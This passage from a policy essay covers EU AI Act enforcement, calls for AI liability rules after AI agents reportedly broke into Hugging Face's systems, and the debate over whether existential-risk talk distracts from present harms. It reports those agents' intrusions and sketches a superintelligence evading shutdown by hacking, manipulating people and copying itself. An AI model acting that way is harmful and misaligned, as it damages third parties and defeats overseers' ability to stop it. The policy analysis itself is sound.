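Most of what Uuk published about these events was reporting. His newsletter's summaries of other people's articles and letters, including Voss's criticism and the November letter, are not statements of his own view. His opening answer in an October podcast, which Jahangir (2026) published as *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, was also mostly reporting. Asked what policymakers were focusing on, he described the new powers, the requests for information, and recent remarks on loss of control by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, and added that Voss had been "very vocal". His only opinion on enforcement in that answer was that 2 August had been a "key milestone".

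His own recommendations that autumn were much more technical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November, Uuk and Eliška Andrš commented on the procedure for cases about AI systems rather than models. They broadly supported the draft, including its rules on access to the case file and its limitation periods. They asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. The first request fits the survey, in which at least two-thirds of respondents thought, for each of the four risks, that whistleblower protection would help. An employee who sees a model misbehave in testing may be the only person outside management who can tell the Commission about it.

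### The renewed calls for a liability law

An AI Act fine goes to the public purse, so it does not compensate a company hacked by someone else's agents. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. After the summer's incidents, several members of the European Parliament, including Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, called for new rules. According to Uuk on the podcast, they argued that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large companies ran experiments that could cause harm. Voss complained that the Commission had neglected liability since the start of its term. But Virkkunen repeatedly said in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

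Slabe would go further and create a new corporate criminal offence for preventable harm by AI agents. The Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability in 2024. This could matter a great deal in a case like Hugging Face's, because without it the victim would have to show what went wrong inside someone else's laboratory.

A liability law could also avoid the argument about testing if lawmakers based it on the harm rather than on whether the model was on the market. It would work best for harms like the summer's intrusions, where the victim survives and can sue. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed anything a developer could pay, so a company facing bankruptcy either way would have little extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Compulsory insurance might restore some of that incentive, but only if insurers could price a disaster that has never happened.

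## The criticism that existential risk distracts from present harms

Many critics object to planning for a disaster that has never happened while AI systems already discriminate, spread misinformation and invade people's privacy. They argue that talk of existential risk makes those harms harder to deal with. Some direct the criticism at Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, because of its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the critics have little evidence.

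### What the critics say

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial complains that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risk. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an early scholarly response, quotes the editorial's view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

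Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020 and later founded the research institute DAIR, is more concerned with responsibility. In *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*, Pringle (2023) quotes her as saying that the idea of machines thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". A company can then blame a mysterious, super-powerful technology for the results of its own choices. Gebru called this "extremely distracting".

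She had already clashed with the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had co-written. She and her co-authors replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that critics accused the Institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of racist and sexist bias, and that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to it.

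Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País in April 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would destroy humanity. She said that putting all the focus on that idea takes attention from things that matter now. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case on a blog that aims partly to improve the effective altruism movement (Thorstad 2024, *Blog update*). He argues that companies use existential risk to look safety-minded while avoiding pressure over the harm they are doing, and that political leaders use it to hide their own failures.

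Together these complaints make a fairly strong case. Officials have limited time, and a company loses nothing today by agreeing that future AI might be dangerous, whereas a rule against discrimination would apply to products it already sells. The companies with the most influence over the debate therefore have a reason to prefer that it focus on future risks.

A person can accept this criticism without believing that extinction is impossible. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives when existing models already need governing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argues that policymakers should understand the existential threat but, with limited resources, spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

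### The Distraction Argument and the reply

Uuk, Torben Swoboda, Lode Lauwaert and four others released a reply to this criticism as a preprint in January 2025 and published it that November in *Ethics and Information Technology*. In the preprint, they point out that the critics had mostly made their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, so they rebuilt it as a formal argument. They wanted a plausible version of the reasoning and did not try to match any one critic's views.

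Their version of the Distraction Argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Tech executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

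The conclusion is that existential-risk talk does distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Extra money also need not distract from present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them.

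They accept that tech executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk. The executives' prominence probably comes from their existing wealth and power, as it did in the tobacco and energy industries, where executives usually played risks down. Lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but companies in many markets lobby for it, and existential risk gives lawmakers another reason to regulate.

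The preprint offers two counterexamples to the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Later that year OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. The co-authors think this suggests that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of all harms rather than using extinction as a diversion. They accept that abstract talk about future systems could distract if it played down current harms. However, a company that tried this would risk frightening voters and politicians into demanding more regulation straight away.

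Their evidence about politicians comes mainly from the United States. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The co-authors accept that laws could in principle distract from present harms, for example if companies' duties began only when AI reached some future level of capability.

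They also doubt the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that worry about extinction may lead people to consider a wider range of dangers. They cite a 2023 blog post which found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations in the field were still getting funding.

But they concede that there may be some trade-offs. Someone concerned with current harms might prioritize data governance, such as removing biased and toxic material from training data, which would be ineffective on some views of existential risk. A developer with one budget would have to choose. The two priorities sometimes overlap, since the EU's Code of Practice lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, but a filter for material on pathogens won't remove racial bias.

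### How far the reply succeeds

Swoboda and colleagues show that the critics have not proved their claim, but not that the claim is false. A critic needs only one of the four effects to be real and to distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine all four but accept that three could distract, so their case depends heavily on denying that those three exist or that existential-risk talk causes them. On causes, they mostly argue that something else is a more plausible explanation. But existential-risk talk could still have added to the investment boom even if ChatGPT accounts for most of it.

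The formal version's four effects also leave out Gebru's best point, that companies avoid responsibility by treating AI as an independent agent. Her point has become more relevant since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The phrase "rogue agents" can make a company's decisions about how to secure its own tests sound like bad luck. In that case, at least, the European Commission questioned the companies.

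The American political evidence is weaker than it appears. California's legislature spent time passing the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom vetoed it, and one of his reasons was the burden on companies, which has nothing to do with protecting people from present harms. The examples also date from 2023 and 2024, when interest in every aspect of AI was growing, so attention to bias could have grown even if talk of extinction slowed that growth.

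There is better evidence about the public. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that people remained aware of present threats even when confronted with apocalyptic warnings. This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about discrimination. It doesn't settle the question for regulators, because people can easily worry about both risks, but time an official spends on loss of control is no longer available for work on bias.

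The claim that attention isn't zero-sum can also support the critics. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that refocusing on present concerns would also help against longer-term risks. If work on one kind of risk helps with the other, a regulator could reasonably start with the harms already affecting people.

Uuk also has a stake in the answer because critics have named his employer. However, the paper states his affiliation, and he is one of seven co-authors.

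### The 2025 dispute over fundamental rights in the draft Code

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is a closer test of the criticism than the paper's political examples, none of which comes from the EU. The first draft, in late 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, including loss of control, CBRN risks and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face staff complained in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the list favoured remote dangers over likely ones, such as widespread failures in badly deployed software. They warned that risks with better evidence were "likely to go under-resourced". The digital-rights group CDT (2024) similarly told the drafters they were neglecting evidenced risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

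Hugging Face also called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had been right about the missing definition, which the final Code supplied, but it had badly underrated the danger. It had judged cyberattacks more accurately, considering them one of the better-grounded risks on the list.

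The third draft, in March 2025, went further in the direction the critics feared. It divided systemic risks into a compulsory list, which included loss of control, and an optional one, which now included discrimination and privacy. However, the drafters also made some potentially catastrophic risks optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* shows that the optional list also contained major accidents and risks to public health and critical infrastructure.

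CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports that the drafters made some risks optional because they considered them "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act or by other EU laws, and because they seemed to require a systemic risk to result directly from a model's most advanced capabilities. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, the drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by following safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

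This is the best evidence that the distraction is real, though the cause is indirect. The drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory list because they borrowed from companies whose frameworks focused on extreme risks, not because anyone argued that extinction mattered more. Talk of existential risk had probably helped shape those frameworks. This indirect influence resembles the third alleged effect, for which Swoboda and colleagues had found little evidence. The signatories also feared that the drafters were under pressure to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign it.

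The claim that other laws would fill the gap was weak. CDT points out that a product built on a risky model may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. The Act's fundamental rights impact assessments apply only to public authorities and some private bodies. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also cites research in which larger models became more prejudiced against African American English even as they understood it better. If that result holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability and would count as systemic even under the drafters' narrow reading.

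Later that month eight people who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. They wrote that they had never meant to let companies choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk group, but once it does, the company must assess all the model's systemic risks. In 2026 the same three members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules after the break-ins by AI agents, so at least for them, concern about rights did not compete with concern about uncontrolled AI.

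The drafters made some concessions. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, an organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomes the final text for dropping the two lists and including fundamental rights among the risks that companies must consider. Companies must also report serious violations of fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. ALLAI concludes that the Code no longer treats these risks as secondary. This is a little generous, because discrimination is still not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

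The Future of Life Institute did not sign the civil-society letter, but that is weak evidence of its position. Uuk's research suggests he would include rights, since his taxonomy lists discrimination and his expert survey asked about harmful bias. In July 2025 he and Laura Caroli complained more generally that the drafters had weakened the Code.

Later events give some support to the critics' worry about regulators' time. Since August 2026, the Commission's reported questions to developers have been about safety measures and the break-ins. But a break-in at a real company is a present harm, so these questions hardly show that regulators are neglecting real dangers for hypothetical ones.

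### Two other arguments against focusing on existential risk

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the Argument from Human Frailty, whose premise is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or believing the hype. If so, people can reduce existential risk by reducing those failings, which they already have other reasons to do. They would then have little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover. This argument might appeal to EU lawmakers, because product-safety rules already deal with careless design and foreseeable misuse.

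The co-authors' best answer is that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that every disaster requires a human failing, since researchers working separately could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. A defender of the premise could call that a failing too, but then every harm from technology would involve one and the premise would be uninformative. The co-authors add that humanity may get only one chance with superintelligence, and that people may be too limited to manage it. That last point is also a problem for the co-authors, because people that limited might misjudge the scenarios they study.

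According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people would have several opportunities to stop a dangerous superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one". In Noema, Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the economy was fully automated, and that governments could keep it away from weapons. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't just notice and turn the computers off. He has since warned of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

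Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, obtain weapons by hacking and copy itself before anyone switched it off. Much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at almost everything. A dangerous but less capable system might still need its data centre, and its operators might still be able to shut it down.

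They think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but it works only if developers recognise the danger in time and competitors agree to stop. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, researchers still understand little of how models work, and no leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The AI Act's risk assessments before release are a legal version of this checkpoint. They avoid part of the coordination problem by binding every provider that sells in the EU, but they still rely largely on each company to recognise the danger in its own model.
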